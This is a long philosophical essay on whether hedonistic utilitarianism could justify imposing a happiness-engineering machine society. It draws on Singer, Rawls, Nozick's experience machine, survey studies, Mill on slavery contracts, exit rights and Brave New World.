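Someone who values liberty only for the happiness it brings will not be much troubled that the machine society is illiberal. Frischmann and Selinger expected even the most committed hedonist to hesitate before imposing a machine life on other people, and they put the case to Peter Singer. After some discussion, he replied that he was "a sufficiently hardcore hedonist" to regard democracy as a means to an end. Democracy might be better than any other system, he said, but it had come nowhere near producing optimum happiness for all sentient beings. He added that if we could really imagine achieving that for ever, it would be worth more than democracy.

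Singer's condition asks for more than the machine offers, because the machine serves human beings and he wanted happiness for every creature that can feel, including pigs and chickens. He also spoke of giving up democracy, whereas the objection to the machine rests on the liberal principle that people should set their own ends. This second difference matters little to a hedonistic utilitarian, though, because she regards both democracy and letting people choose their own ends as means to happiness.

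### The case for the machine

A man with a kidney stone knows without any theory that his pain is bad, and it would be just as bad if a stranger had it. Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016) build on this thought in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, a reply to critics of their book *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), which defends the ethics of the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick. They hold that people have most reason to do whatever is impartially best. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a shipwreck survivor who can save either himself or a stranger with more years to live, and thought the survivor would have sufficient reason to save himself. Singer and de Lazari-Radek answer that the stranger has the stronger reason to hope for rescue, because she would lose more happy years.

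Singer and de Lazari-Radek use evolution to explain the intuition that we should favour ourselves and our relatives. Natural selection favours creatures that do this, whether or not it is right, so a strong feeling that it is right is poor evidence. Selection does not favour sacrifices for strangers, so people who accept impartial benevolence are more likely to have reached it by reasoning. Singer and de Lazari-Radek call this argument persuasive but not decisive. A hedonist could try to explain away the love of independence the same way, and attribute refusals to plug into an experience machine to attachment to the status quo. But evolution also gave us our liking for pleasure, so the same kind of argument can count against hedonism.

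Her best argument is about scale. Hundreds of millions of people live in extreme poverty or constant pain, and many of them have little freedom for a machine to take away. A girl who dies of malaria at four never forms a conception of the good. Anyone who rejects the machine leaves such children to die to preserve a freedom that luckier people enjoy. A liberal who accepts this should be able to say how much agony that freedom is worth, and few would want to give a figure.

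Jeremy Bentham had already considered the complaint that such schemes turn people into machines. His 1787 letters from the Russian Empire described the Panopticon, a circular building in which an inspector at the centre can watch everyone around the edge. He discussed using it for prisons, madhouses and hospitals, and then for schools, where he wondered whether constant watching might replace the spirit of a free citizen with a soldier's mechanical discipline or a monk's austerity, and so produce "machines under the similitude of men". He decided that what mattered was whether the discipline would increase or reduce happiness. As long as the pupils were happy, he wrote, "I should not care" whether people called them soldiers, monks or machines.

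Bentham was writing about schoolchildren, in a letter full of jokes, and was not proposing a plan for the whole of society. But his reasoning does not depend on the pupils' age.

The case for the machine requires that hedonism is true, that its truth would entitle a perfect builder to impose it, and that some actual builder can be trusted to do so. The accountant's sister accepts the first claim but denies that it entitles anybody to impose hedonism. Someone could also accept the first two claims and still vote against every actual builder who came forward, because none of them deserved that much trust.

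### Is pleasure the only good?

In *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*, Roger Crisp thinks Nozick's tank has distracted people from the real objection to hedonism, which is that things other than pleasure may also be good. One can test this without a tank by comparing two people whose lives contain equal pleasure but only one of whom knows a great deal. Crisp also imagines a shared virtual world that has much of what the tank lacks, because people there make choices, form friendships and overcome difficulties. The machine society could likewise offer knowledge and friends, but not self-chosen ends, so its critics need to show that such ends have value apart from the enjoyment they bring.

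In the preface to the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1999), Rawls wrote that he wanted an alternative to utilitarianism chiefly because he thought it could not adequately account for citizens' basic rights and liberties. Near the end of the book he criticised hedonism, which he treated as a search for a dominant end, a single aim to which a person subordinates all others. One of his examples of a dominant end came from Ignatius of Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits, who taught that people should choose between health and sickness, or riches and poverty, only according to which helps them serve God. Rawls granted that someone could live this way without contradiction, but he thought it would strike most people as irrational, or even mad, because human beings have many different aims and their good is just as varied.

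Rawls argued that caring above all about one quality of one's own feelings is as unbalanced as caring above all about power or wealth. Pleasure looks less fanatical than Loyola's aim because many pursuits produce it. It also seems to offer a way to choose between them, since someone torn between the office and the monastery could compare the pleasure each would bring. Rawls doubted that this would settle the choice, because pleasures differ in kind and a person still has to decide how to weigh a short, intense one against a long, mild one.

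A hedonist can answer that she is explaining what makes friendship and music good for people, without telling them what to aim at. People may enjoy both more if they forget about pleasure, as Mill came to think, and her own life can be as varied as Rawls's. This is a good defence of hedonism as a theory of well-being, but the machine's builders cannot use it, because their system would always aim at pleasure on everyone's behalf and would keep friendship and music only as long as they produced enough of it.

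The complaint about method is harder to answer, and Singer and de Lazari-Radek admit that they have not solved everything. If pleasure is one particular kind of feeling, as sweetness is one kind of taste, some people may not want it, and hedonists would be recommending something unconnected to anything those people desire or value. If pleasure is whatever feeling people want for its own sake, the theory depends on desire after all. Adam Shriver's research on how the brain handles pleasure and pain has also left Singer and de Lazari-Radek unsure whether the two lie on a single scale. If they do not, the builders would have to decide how many slightly nicer breakfasts make up for one migraine, because no sensor could measure that.

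### Liberty as a means to happiness

Even if hedonism is true, Rawls would deny that anyone has the right to impose it on citizens who can reasonably reject it. A hedonistic utilitarian cannot use that argument, so she has to defend liberty by its results.

Singer and de Lazari-Radek hold that someone who prefers strawberry sorbet to toffee but knowingly chooses the toffee has done something slightly wrong, because she has brought less pleasure into the world. They know this sounds absurd, but they see reasons not to criticise her. One is that people may be happier on the whole if they can choose freely in some parts of their lives.

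The British philosopher David Pearce (1995) makes a similar argument in *The Hedonistic Imperative*, which proposes abolishing suffering in all sentient life through genetic engineering and nanotechnology. He calls the outcome "ethically mandatory" and predicts that deliberately recreating today's ordinary states of mind "may be outlawed as cruel and immoral". Yet he opposes forcing happiness on anyone. In *Objections*, a set of replies he added later, he advocates abolishing involuntary suffering but only predicts that all suffering will disappear, because our descendants will no more choose it than we would choose surgery without an anaesthetic. He argues that compulsion is not a truly utilitarian policy, since even a hint of it distresses most people and so defeats the utilitarian's own ends.

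Suppose a machine would give each of 1,000 people 10 units of happiness, but 100 of them hate the idea and would each suffer 15 units of distress if forced to use it. People who don't use it neither gain nor lose.

- voluntary use: 900 × 10 = 9,000
- compulsion: (1,000 × 10) − (100 × 15) = 8,500
- compulsion, if the machine also removes the distress: 1,000 × 10 = 10,000

A utilitarian should leave the 100 objectors alone while the distress lasts, but force them to use the machine once it can remove that distress. The number of objectors makes no difference. Even with 500, compulsion would produce more happiness once each objector's distress fell below the 10 units he stood to gain. Pearce could also count everyone else's unease. If each of the 900 willing users lost 1 unit from living under compulsion, the total would fall to 7,600. But a machine that could remove the objectors' distress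 could presumably remove this unease too.

Pearce's argument also weakens over time, even if nobody tampers with resentment. If the 10 units are a yearly gain and the distress comes only once, compulsion has the higher total by the end of the second year, at 18,500 units to 18,000 for voluntary use. Pearce sees the difficulty. He asks what a few minutes of unpleasantness matter compared with an eternity of bliss, and he concedes that our own advanced descendants might see us as we see toddlers, whom we make swallow foul-tasting medicine. He writes that a libertarian must presumably let people go on hurting themselves, but he finds this hard to reconcile with a utilitarian ethic.

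The 100 objectors could fairly say that the sum misrepresents their objection by treating it as a wish to avoid the distress of compulsion. They refuse the machine because they have something else to live for and think that nobody has the right to take it away, which is also why compulsion would distress them. If the machine removes their distress, their objection no longer affects the sum, even though nobody has answered it.

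A hedonist about well-being does not have to add up units. Arneson, in *Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism*, is not convinced by Rawls's rule of making the worst-off as well off as possible, but he thinks Rawls showed that simple addition is only one possible rule among many. The choice of rule can matter to the objectors. Suppose the machine works less well when some people stay out, so that each willing user gets only 9 units. Voluntary use then yields 8,100 and compulsion 8,500. Addition favours compulsion, while Rawls's rule, applied to happiness, forbids it, because the objectors would end up at minus 5 instead of 0. But if compulsion caused the objectors no distress, it would raise the worst-off from 0 to 10, and both rules would require it.

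### People who would swap any aim

In *Social Unity and Primary Goods* (1982), Rawls asked what people would have to be like for such sums to settle questions of justice. He argued that economists in the utilitarian tradition assume all rational members of society pursue one common good, the greatest social utility. To rank everyone's satisfaction on a single public scale, they have to picture citizens as what he called "bare persons", who would give up any conviction or loyalty for another that promised more satisfaction. A bare person in the accountant's place would accept a treatment that turned his love of God into an equally strong love of golf and made him slightly happier. Rawls thought such a person no longer led a life expressing a character of his own. He preferred to see society as cooperation for mutual advantage among people whose final ends differ.

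Some people plainly ought to make a swap like this. A man who has spent twenty years planning revenge on his brother should take up golf instead, and a hedonist can say so. She can add that utilitarianism does not require such detachment. Deep loyalties are among the main sources of happiness, so a society of bare persons would probably be miserable, and a sensible utilitarian would leave most attachments alone.

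Her answer is convincing if governments can change people's attachments only painfully. But the machine could painlessly give the accountant a new loyalty as deep as the old one. It could therefore treat everybody as a bare person even though nobody was one. A hedonist will say that nobody has lost anything, because the golfer is content. A liberal will answer that the monk has lost something, and some philosophers would add that a good he never endorsed could not have benefited him.

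### Coercion in the service of people's own goals

People can argue for taking choices away without holding any view about pleasure. In *Against Autonomy*, the American philosopher Sarah Conly argues that respect for autonomy assumes people choose rationally, and that psychology and behavioural economics have shown how often they don't. If a man is about to drink antifreeze because he thinks it is a sports drink, any decent person will stop him. Conly thinks many familiar choices are similar mistakes, except that telling people the facts does not stop them. Smokers typically wish they had never started, yet about a fifth of American adults smoked when she wrote the book. She would ban cigarettes and trans fats, make restaurants serve smaller portions, and require people to save more.

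Conly objects to nudges because they manipulate people and still leave them free to choose badly. She also finds no natural line between acceptable and unacceptable paternalism. She judges a law by whether its benefits to people outweigh its burdens on them, including the psychological burden.

Even so, her argument does not directly justify the machine. Gerald Dworkin points out in his review of *Against Autonomy* that she wants to promote each person's own good as that person sees it. Her laws might help the accountant live long enough to enjoy the monastery, but she could not justify keeping him out of it merely because the office would be more pleasant. Her argument would not cover a machine that changed his ends. Such a machine would also influence people without their noticing, which is the fault she finds in nudges.

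In practice it is hard to serve people's ends without choosing among them. Dworkin complains that many of Conly's examples assume people put health first. He lists some who do not, including Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse blood transfusions, cancer patients who refuse chemotherapy to stay fertile, and Justice Jackson, who ignored warnings that he would die sooner if he went on working. A planner could make the same mistake about happiness. If he assumed that everyone wants it above all else and is bad at getting it, he could defend the machine in the same way as a seat belt law, as a means of helping people get what they already want.

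Some of the usual objections to coercive laws would not apply to the machine. Dworkin thinks it unfair to fine or imprison people for mere imprudence, but the machine would rarely punish anyone. It might also remove nearly all of the psychological burden that Conly counts against such laws. Dworkin's objection about liberty is harder to avoid. Conly treats liberty as one good among others, which a government may sometimes restrict to promote people's good overall. Dworkin follows Mill in thinking that deciding how to live is central to a person's worth, and that some values should be honoured rather than promoted. A cost-benefit test cannot account for such values. He concludes that the dispute over paternalism is partly about facts but crucially about different ideals of the person.

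### Whom could people trust with it?

Conly argues that bad reasoning is a general human failing, so it gives no group a claim to rule the rest, and she wants elected governments to pass the laws she proposes. Her evidence also counts against the machine's builders, who would be as prone to error as everyone else and would have to be right about both what is good and how to produce it.

Singer has said things that support both answers. In Conversations with Tyler's *Peter Singer on Utilitarianism, Influence, and Controversial Ideas* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen asked whether he would fight alongside aliens who might do away with humanity and be happier on Earth than we are. Singer said he would, if they were wiser than us, gave full weight to human interests and had calculated correctly. When Cowen changed the example so that the aliens were only happier than us, Singer still took their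 side. But he also said that people who cannot be confident of their calculations should sometimes follow ordinary rules. He thought that Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur later convicted of fraud, had been too sure that he could get things right.

Cowen once offered Bankman-Fried an imaginary bet, with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second, equally happy Earth and a 49 per cent chance of wiping out the one we have. Bankman-Fried said he would take it and keep playing, double or nothing. Each round raises the expected amount of happiness by 2 per cent, but the chance that anyone is left after ten rounds is about 1 in 840. Singer called this a baffling problem for people who maximise expected utility and did not claim to have solved it. Building a machine that cannot be switched off would also be a bet with everyone's lives, and a loss could not be reversed. Anyone who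 is not certain that hedonism is true, or that the builders can be trusted, therefore has a reason to refuse even if they do not value liberty for its own sake.

Ordinary rules offer less reassurance because hedonists do not always keep to them. Singer and de Lazari-Radek defend Sidgwick's idea of esoteric morality, which holds that it can be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do or recommend openly. The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that the rules that determine right and wrong must be public. Singer told Cowen that he was thinking more of cases like a justified lie than of spreading false general ideas. But a builder of the engineered society who accepted the doctrine could defend everyone's liberty in public and start work in secret, without his neighbours being able to tell.

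Right after saying that he wouldn't mind happy machines, Bentham warned that anyone who founded such a school "had need to be very sure of the master", because the boy's mind would belong to the master as surely as his body came from his father. He joked that a rich founder could raise pupils to believe that the moon was made of green cheese. When he imagined a foundling hospital on the same plan, he would let the parents look in from the master's lodge as often as they wished. These visits offer some protection because the parents grew up elsewhere, but in the machine society the parents would have had the same master as their children.

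### When the alternative is the world as it is

Frischmann and Selinger admit that a straight choice between the machine and today's world might be very difficult, so they do not treat free choice as absolute. Anyone who finds it difficult is already weighing happiness against liberty, and is closer to Singer than the language of the charge suggests.

Their answer is that people can build better worlds than either. A hedonist may reply that free people have had centuries to do so and have mostly failed. It is fair to compare the machine with what people will probably do rather than the best they could do. But then the comparison must also use the machine that real builders would probably make, including their mistakes.

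In the example of 1,000 people, 9,000 of the 10,000 units on offer go to people who want the machine, so compulsion would add only the other 1,000. Leaving aside small children, who cannot volunteer, the misery of the present world is therefore a strong reason to offer the machine but a much weaker reason to force it on those who decline.

This changes if the machine cannot work with a plug. The only alternative to compulsion is then to have no machine, so if 100 people refuse, the other 900 lose everything they would have gained. A utilitarian would have to go ahead even while the objectors' distress lasted, since 8,500 units are far better than none, and many people who are not utilitarians would at least be tempted. But only builders who have tried and failed to include a way out can use this excuse.

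## What if people choose the machine, one by one or by majority?

Builders who cannot include a way out have less to justify if nearly everyone would enter the machine willingly. Nozick assumed that most people would refuse to enter his experience machine, but he did not ask them. In later surveys, people's answers have depended heavily on how the question was worded.

### What people say they would choose

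The philosopher Dan Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, presented Nozick's original story to 79 first-year philosophy and marketing students, and 66 of them (84 per cent) refused to plug in. About a third of the refusers gave reasons that the story rules out. Weijers also suspected status quo bias, an inappropriate preference for keeping things as they are. Readers of Nozick's story believe they are living in reality, so their refusal may show that they value reality, or only that they are attached to the life they have.

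Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student in North Carolina, had tried to separate these two explanations in 2010 by reversing the story. He asked undergraduates to imagine learning that they had been plugged into an experience machine by mistake all their lives, and being offered the chance to unplug. He gave each of three versions, which differed in what they said about the students' real lives, to 24 students. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54 per cent said they would unplug if they knew nothing about their real lives, 13 per cent if they would wake up in a maximum security prison, and 50 per cent if they would wake up as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

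The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites only the 13 per cent figure. This exaggerates the effect of reversing the story, since wanting to stay out of prison is hardly a bias. The Monaco result is more informative, because half the students turned down a life that was real and luxurious. But unplugging would also have meant losing everyone they knew, and with 24 students the true figure could easily be 20 percentage points higher or lower.

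Weijers tried to remove the bias in both directions. He told 77 students about a stranger, Boris, who has just learned that he has spent half his life on a machine and half in reality, and that most of his enjoyable experiences happened on the machine. Boris must now choose one or the other for good. Asked what would be best for him, 54.5 per cent of the students chose the machine.

*Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018), a set of conference slides, breaks down the gap of roughly 40 points between this result and the one for Nozick's story. Cleaning up the story accounted for 16 points, asking about a stranger for 12, and splitting the stranger's past between machine and reality for another 12. The effect of asking about a stranger matters for anyone thinking of building a machine for other people. Weijers thought detachment made people more rational, but it may also make them care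 less about what somebody else is attached to. If so, a planner choosing for billions of strangers would be more likely to pick the machine than any of those strangers would be when choosing for themselves.

People are also more willing to use a less drastic device. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that 29 per cent of their subjects would use an experience machine, 53 per cent would take a pill with similar effects on how they felt, and 89 per cent would take a pill that improved their general functioning. The Internet Encyclopedia article points out that the experience pill leaves perception of the world intact, so the people who chose it were not giving up reality.

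In most of these stories the machine also offers much more pleasure than life outside, so a person who values both pleasure and reality might reasonably choose it. To remove this difference, Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, rewrote the Boris story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Of 81 people, 73 said he should choose reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia article, the study is badly flawed because it didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland had also asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. On this evidence, most people think contact with reality is worth something, but many would trade it for enough pleasure.

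Recent work has not settled how much of the reluctance is bias. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds risk aversion as a possible cause and notes that users of the virtual world Second Life find meaning in simulated experiences. Frischmann and Selinger suggest instead that most people told they were on a machine would stay where they were because they already believe they have free will and would bet on that belief. Their explanation works only if people doubt what they are told, which they partly admit. Attachment to one's friends is a simpler explanation.

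Nearly all these surveys are about what would be best for one person, and none of the results mentioned so far shows that anyone favours putting others on a machine. Inglis (2021), in *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, came closer to testing this by describing a machine that would give everybody pure pleasure, with no virtual world. Only about 5 per cent of respondents thought this would be a good future. But her machine has no friends or books, while the happy sages of the engineered society would have both.

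Knobe, in *Conflicting Intuitions*, presents evidence that when a thought experiment divides opinion, the conflict is mostly within individuals, who are drawn to both answers, rather than between two firm camps. If that is true of the experience machine, many of the students who chose it for Boris had reservations, and a yes on a form does little to justify something permanent.

Status quo bias is also a problem for any plan to start people off on a machine and let them leave later. People tend to stay where they are, so few would leave, and the builders could not treat this as proof that those who stayed were better off.

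### Must a liberal let people plug themselves in?

Under Mill's harm principle, society may not stop a competent adult from spending every evening on an experience machine, as long as he meets his duties to other people. Plugging in for life is harder to judge, because Mill made an exception for a choice that ends all later choices. In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, he defended the rule that a contract to sell oneself into slavery is void, concluding that the principle of freedom cannot require that someone be "free not to be free". He reasoned that we normally leave people's choices alone out of regard for their liberty, and because a voluntary choice is evidence that they find the result desirable or at least bearable. A man who sells himself into slavery gives up all future use of his liberty in a single act, and his staying is not evidence that he finds slavery bearable, because he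 cannot leave.

Mill thought courts should refuse to enforce a contract of slavery. A person could still serve another for life by continuing to choose it, but no court should send him back if he left. Many countries treat monastic vows this way. A monk can promise obedience until death, and his abbot may hold him to it before God, but the police will not bring him back if he leaves. Mill thought the argument applied well beyond slavery, and he cited Humboldt's view that contracts for personal services should bind people only for a limited time.

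Applied to the machine, the argument allows Nozick's original terms, under which people come out every two years and choose again. It counts against a machine that nobody can leave, and against one that people could leave but would never think to, because they don't know they are on it.

The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg thought that Mill had slipped into paternalism. In *Harm to Self* (1986), he distinguished a person's right to govern his own life from the amount of freedom he will have later. If the right is as complete as Mill said, it includes the right to make a bad bargain with one's future freedom, just as a nation can use its sovereignty to join a larger state. Feinberg thought the law may still refuse to recognise slavery contracts, but for a different reason. Hardly anyone would agree to one with full understanding and without pressure, tests of whether someone had done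 so would be unreliable, and a mistake would be terrible. The state can therefore presume that the choice was not voluntary.

Feinberg seems right that Mill's reason is partly paternalistic, and Feinberg's own reason applies fairly well to the machine. A person considering it cannot know what forty years inside would be like, and the people selling it would have a strong motive to hide the drawbacks. But the presumption would weaken as evidence accumulated. If thousands of people had spent a year in the machine, come out, thought it over and asked to return permanently, Feinberg would have little ground for refusing them, though Mill would still not let them give up the freedom to leave.

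Some pleasures may remove the ability to choose even without a contract. In *Obesity, Wireheads, and the case for and Against Paternalism*, the economist David Friedman discusses the wireheads in Larry Niven's science fiction, who stimulate their brains' pleasure centres with a weak current. The pleasure is so intense that a wirehead may die of thirst because fetching water is too much trouble. Friedman observes that a rational wirehead would take short breaks to eat and drink, if only to stay alive for more pleasure. He sees a milder form of this irrationality in his own failure to lose weight. People evolved to eat when they could because famine might follow, so what they now choose may be a poor guide to what is good for them, and more choice may sometimes leave them worse off.

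Friedman grants that benevolent philosopher kings might do something useful with this argument, but he would not trust an actual government with it. He writes that he may be a bad judge of his own welfare, but almost nobody else can be relied on to give it such high priority. He compares this to the licensing of doctors, which he thinks the profession has used to limit the number of competitors. He would prefer an authority that certifies doctors and leaves patients free to ignore its advice. By analogy, an authority could test pleasure machines and publish the results, but not ban them.

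This is a good argument against letting officials decide, and at least as good an argument against letting the machine's builders decide. It is less helpful to the wirehead, because once the current is on, he no longer weighs anything against the pleasure and certification is no use to him. A soft paternalist could cut the current long enough for him to drink and think, then let him decide. That intrudes much less than a ban, and it protects the independence that Friedman wants to respect.

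Friedman also considers people who would ban wireheading because a life of nothing but pleasure is not a proper human life. He doubts that a state can act on such a view when its citizens disagree about the good. Following Hayek, he compares politics to a market, in which people with different purposes deal with one another, rather than to a football team with one purpose. He calls the arrangement that lets each person pursue his own vision "the liberal compromise". One of his readers objected that somebody always has to make and enforce the rules, so those who decline to impose their vision will end up living under someone else's. The reader has a point about politics, and the same difficulty can arise even when nobody seeks power.

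### How free choices can close an option

Suppose 1,000 people live in a town, and life there depends on company. For most of them it is worth 10 when everyone lives in the town, and it falls in proportion to the share who leave for the machine:

value of life outside = 10 × (1 − share inside)

A life on the machine is worth 6, so nobody whose life outside is worth 10 would go in first. But suppose 410 of the town's 1,000 people are lonely or in pain, and life outside is worth only 3 to them. They go in and gain 3 each. Life outside is then worth 5.9 to the other 590, because 41 per cent of the town has gone, and they do better to follow. The turning point is 40 per cent, at which life outside is worth exactly 6 to them.

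No one was forced, and everyone acted sensibly at each step, yet 590 people end up with 6 when they used to have 10. The town's total falls from 7,130 to 6,000, so if the units measure happiness, a hedonistic utilitarian should regret the result too. The 590 wouldn't gain by leaving the machine, because anyone who left by themselves would find an empty town, and even if they all left together, they would have only 5.9 each.

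A survey in the 2018 slides gives some idea of how strong this pull might be. Weijers asked 140 Americans whether they should accept a permanent place on a machine that serves one person at a time, and 42 per cent said yes. He told another 101 that all their family and friends had already accepted places on machines of their own. The respondents in this group would never meet their relatives again whether or not they accepted, although the machine would supply enhanced imitations of them. Of this group, 68 per cent said yes. The case is imaginary, and losing one's family is worse than losing 40 per cent of one's neighbours. But the answers suggest that many people value reality for the other people in it, and that it loses much of its appeal once those people have gone.

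A liberal will find it hard to say that the first 410 wronged the rest. Nobody owes the town his company, and if people had to stay wherever others would miss them, the accountant could never have entered his monastery. Towns, languages and dance halls have always declined as people left them. When a dance hall closes, people who liked it can find another way to spend Saturday night, but a machine that draws in whole populations could end every other way of living at once.

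The liberal therefore has to look at the rules under which people choose. In the example, paying each of the 590 a subsidy of 0.2 would raise life outside to 6.1 and keep them there. This would cost 118 units, which the 410 could pay out of the 1,230 they gained. Another rule might let people use the machine in the evenings but keep them in town during the day. Both rules interfere with somebody, but they can still fit the ideal of self-chosen ends if more people keep a real choice because of them than lose one.

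### What a way out requires

Exit is a person's real ability to leave an arrangement and live another way. Besides having a way out, the person has to know that other ways of living exist, be able to judge them and bear the losses that come with leaving, and have somewhere to go.

In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick based his picture of a good society on the freedom to leave. He argued that no single community could be best for everyone, because people differ too much. Utopia would be a framework in which people form communities, join those that will have them and leave when they like. A community could impose strict rules that the state could not, such as a ban on books or private property, because its members could go elsewhere.

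A town that engineered its residents' happiness could belong to this framework, and the accountant's sister could move there. Nozick thus defended people's right to live in a way that he thought they should refuse. He distinguished three kinds of utopians. Some would force everyone into one kind of community, missionaries want everyone to join but would only persuade them, and others merely hope that their kind of community can exist. Pearce, who wants to abolish suffering but opposes compulsion, is a missionary. The builders of a machine without a plug belong with those who would use force.

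Nozick saw several of the framework's weak spots. Finding out about other communities takes effort, and some communities will try to keep their members ignorant so that they stay. He thought that children in particular must somehow learn what alternatives the world offers, even if their parents don't want them to, but he did not say who should make sure of this. The 40 per cent example adds another difficulty. Even if everybody were well informed, one community could grow until no other was worth moving to.

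In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), the political theorist Chandran Kukathas pictured a free society as a sea with many islands, each under its own authority. He argued that the state should leave groups alone as long as their members may leave. He did not require groups to educate their members for other lives, and he thought members were still free to leave even when they would have to give up so much that leaving was hard. He considered the wife of a Malay fisherman free, even though she had never thought of living any other way, because nobody forced her to live against her conscience.

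Susan Moller Okin, a feminist political philosopher, argued in a 2002 article that such a right of exit is often least useful to the people who need it most. In many traditional groups, girls get less schooling than boys, marry younger and learn early that their place is to obey. A twenty-five-year-old woman with three children, no income and no friends outside the group may have a legal right to leave, but she would lose her family and everything familiar if she did. Many women in that position cannot seriously imagine leaving. Okin added that they may prefer to stay and be treated fairly.

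Her criticism is convincing about how hard it is to leave and about the capacity to judge. Kukathas could reply that a state strong enough to guarantee everyone a realistic exit would have to supervise how every family raises its children, and would then impose its own view of a good life. That danger is real, and the state should be careful how it helps people leave, but it is a poor reason to tell the woman of twenty-five that she is already free to go.

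The machine society would fail even Kukathas's test. He held that freedom to leave a group depends on a wider society that is open to those who leave, and a machine that covers the Earth has no society outside it. It would also put everybody in something like the position of Okin's young mother. People who had let a system find their way, choose their company and settle their quarrels since childhood would lack the skills to live outside it, even if someone set aside land for them.

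Frischmann and Selinger's "freedom to be off" doesn't require people to move away, unlike the exits that Nozick and Kukathas had in mind. They use "off" to mean not always being on, and they want builders to leave room for it in homes, streets and workplaces. A woman could walk to work without any system recording or guiding her, and still live next door to people who like being guided. She would keep her friends and her job, which would make being off much easier. She would also keep practising the skills she would need if she ever wanted to be off for longer.

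This freedom would require more than a switch in every house. If every shop needed a connected device to take payment and every employer needed one to assign work, a person who switched off could not work or buy bread. Someone would have to keep cash desks, printed maps and unmonitored streets in use, and people who never wanted them would help to pay. How much they should pay is a fair question for politics. Frischmann and Selinger set no figure, but they ask for both negative and positive liberties, so permission to switch off would not be enough for them.

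### If a majority votes for the machine

In the town of 1,000, a vote at the start could have preserved life outside the machine, because the 590 who preferred it would have outvoted the other 410. When people chose one by one, everyone ended up inside. A majority vote can protect an option that individual choices would eliminate, though in this case the 410 would have been worse off, staying at 3.

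Frischmann and Selinger write that even if most people said they would build the machine, this would "not provide sufficient justification". Their first reason is that people's preferences depend on their surroundings, so it is hard to give full credit to preferences that put little value on free will. But votes against the machine also depend on the voters' surroundings, as Frischmann and Selinger admit elsewhere, so they cannot discount only the preferences they dislike.

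Their second reason is stronger. They argue that deferring to people's choices makes sense only if those people have free will and can act on it. But then it seems wrong for those people to deny the same capacities to later generations. The argument resembles Mill's on slavery, except that Mill's slave gives up his own future liberty, while the voters would mostly be giving up other people's. Feinberg's defence of the slave's bargain does not justify the voters' choice, since a right to govern one's own life does not include a right to give up one's descendants' liberty.

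A hedonist can reject the premise, since she defers to people's choices only because they usually know what they enjoy. But then the vote does not justify the machine for her, and she would have had the same reason to build it if the majority had voted no.

The more troubling objection comes from democrats, who can ask what entitles two professors, or a constitutional court that agreed with them, to overrule everyone else. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that people disagree in good faith about rights as well as about the good life. A majority vote treats them as equals by giving each person's view the same weight, while a court that strikes down the result gives more weight to the views of a few judges. Frischmann and Selinger acknowledge in a note that disputes between liberalism and paternalism usually come down to the question "Who Decides?"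 On Waldron's view, supporters of the ideal of self-chosen ends should have to win votes for it, as supporters of any other position do.

If the machine's opponents lose a vote by 600 to 400, the democratic case for accepting the result depends partly on their chance to try again. They can argue, organise and win next time, and the majority knows that it may be the minority one day. A machine that nobody can switch off removes that chance. If the next nine generations are the same size, 10,000 people will live under the decision, and only 6 per cent of them will have voted for it. A democrat who thinks everybody's view should count equally cannot easily defend letting those 600 people decide for all the others.

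A democrat can oppose an irreversible machine without opposing majority rule, because voters who simply refuse it this year leave next year's voters free to build it, but nobody can refuse it once it is built. A permanent ban would be different, since it would bind people who never voted for it, as every constitution does. However, people who might have had far happier lives will die during the wait, so this argument is no reason to keep refusing a machine that people could switch off again.

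Frischmann and Selinger support their concern for later generations with an idea they find in Abraham Lincoln's Lyceum Address of 1838. Each generation inherits laws, institutions and liberties that it did little to earn, and owes it to its ancestors and descendants to pass them on. Enjoying the inheritance and then using it up would be a kind of unjust enrichment, though they grant that the legal analogy is imperfect. The duty is vaguer than it sounds, because Americans of Lincoln's time had also inherited slavery, and Frischmann and Selinger themselves accept that wide endorsement doesn't make an ideal worth preserving. A generation that built the machine might claim to be passing on something better than liberty. The most defensible version of the duty is to leave descendants able to keep what they find good in the inheritance and discard the rest. A generation that built the machine would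 fail in that duty, however happy its descendants were.

In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson used mortality tables to calculate that most of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about nineteen years, and concluded that no law should last longer than that without a new vote. Madison replied that later generations may fairly help to pay for some things done for their benefit, such as a war of independence, and that laws which kept expiring would leave everyone's property and plans uncertain. Madison was probably right about ordinary laws, but Jefferson's rule is attractive for the machine, because a project that claims to make everyone as happy as possible should be able to win a vote every nineteen years. Voters who had never lived outside the machine would have nothing to compare it with, however, so its builders would have to maintain some of the outside world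 and let people live there for a time before each vote.

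## What if people are shaped to want it?

Even a vote every nineteen years would mean little if the machine had shaped the voters to want it. In the hardest case for Frischmann and Selinger, the machine arrives over several decades, each generation finds it more natural than the last, and eventually everyone approves. *Utopia?* grants that some people today would refuse it for good reasons, but doubts that anyone could find such people in the future. It favors preserving the chance that objectors will exist, but briefly questions whether that chance matters. If nobody objects, it is hard to identify anyone the machine has wronged.

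Two well-known novels describe societies of this kind, one as a warning and the other as a recommendation.

### Brave New World

In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), the World State grows people in bottles and sorts them into five castes, from the Alphas, who run things, down to the Epsilons, who do the simplest labour. Technicians stunt the minds of lower-caste embryos by limiting their oxygen. Nurses show Delta babies books and flowers, then frighten them with sirens and electric shocks until they develop a lifelong aversion to both. The state does this because reading might undo their conditioning and a love of flowers creates no demand for factory goods. At night, loudspeakers play recordings that tell sleeping children how glad they are to belong to their caste. The director of the hatchery explains that the secret of happiness is liking what one has to do.

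People take soma, a drug that leaves no hangover, to remove any remaining unhappiness. When Bernard Marx, a discontented Alpha, asks Lenina Crowne whether she wishes she were free, she doesn't know what he means and tells him she is free to have the most wonderful time.

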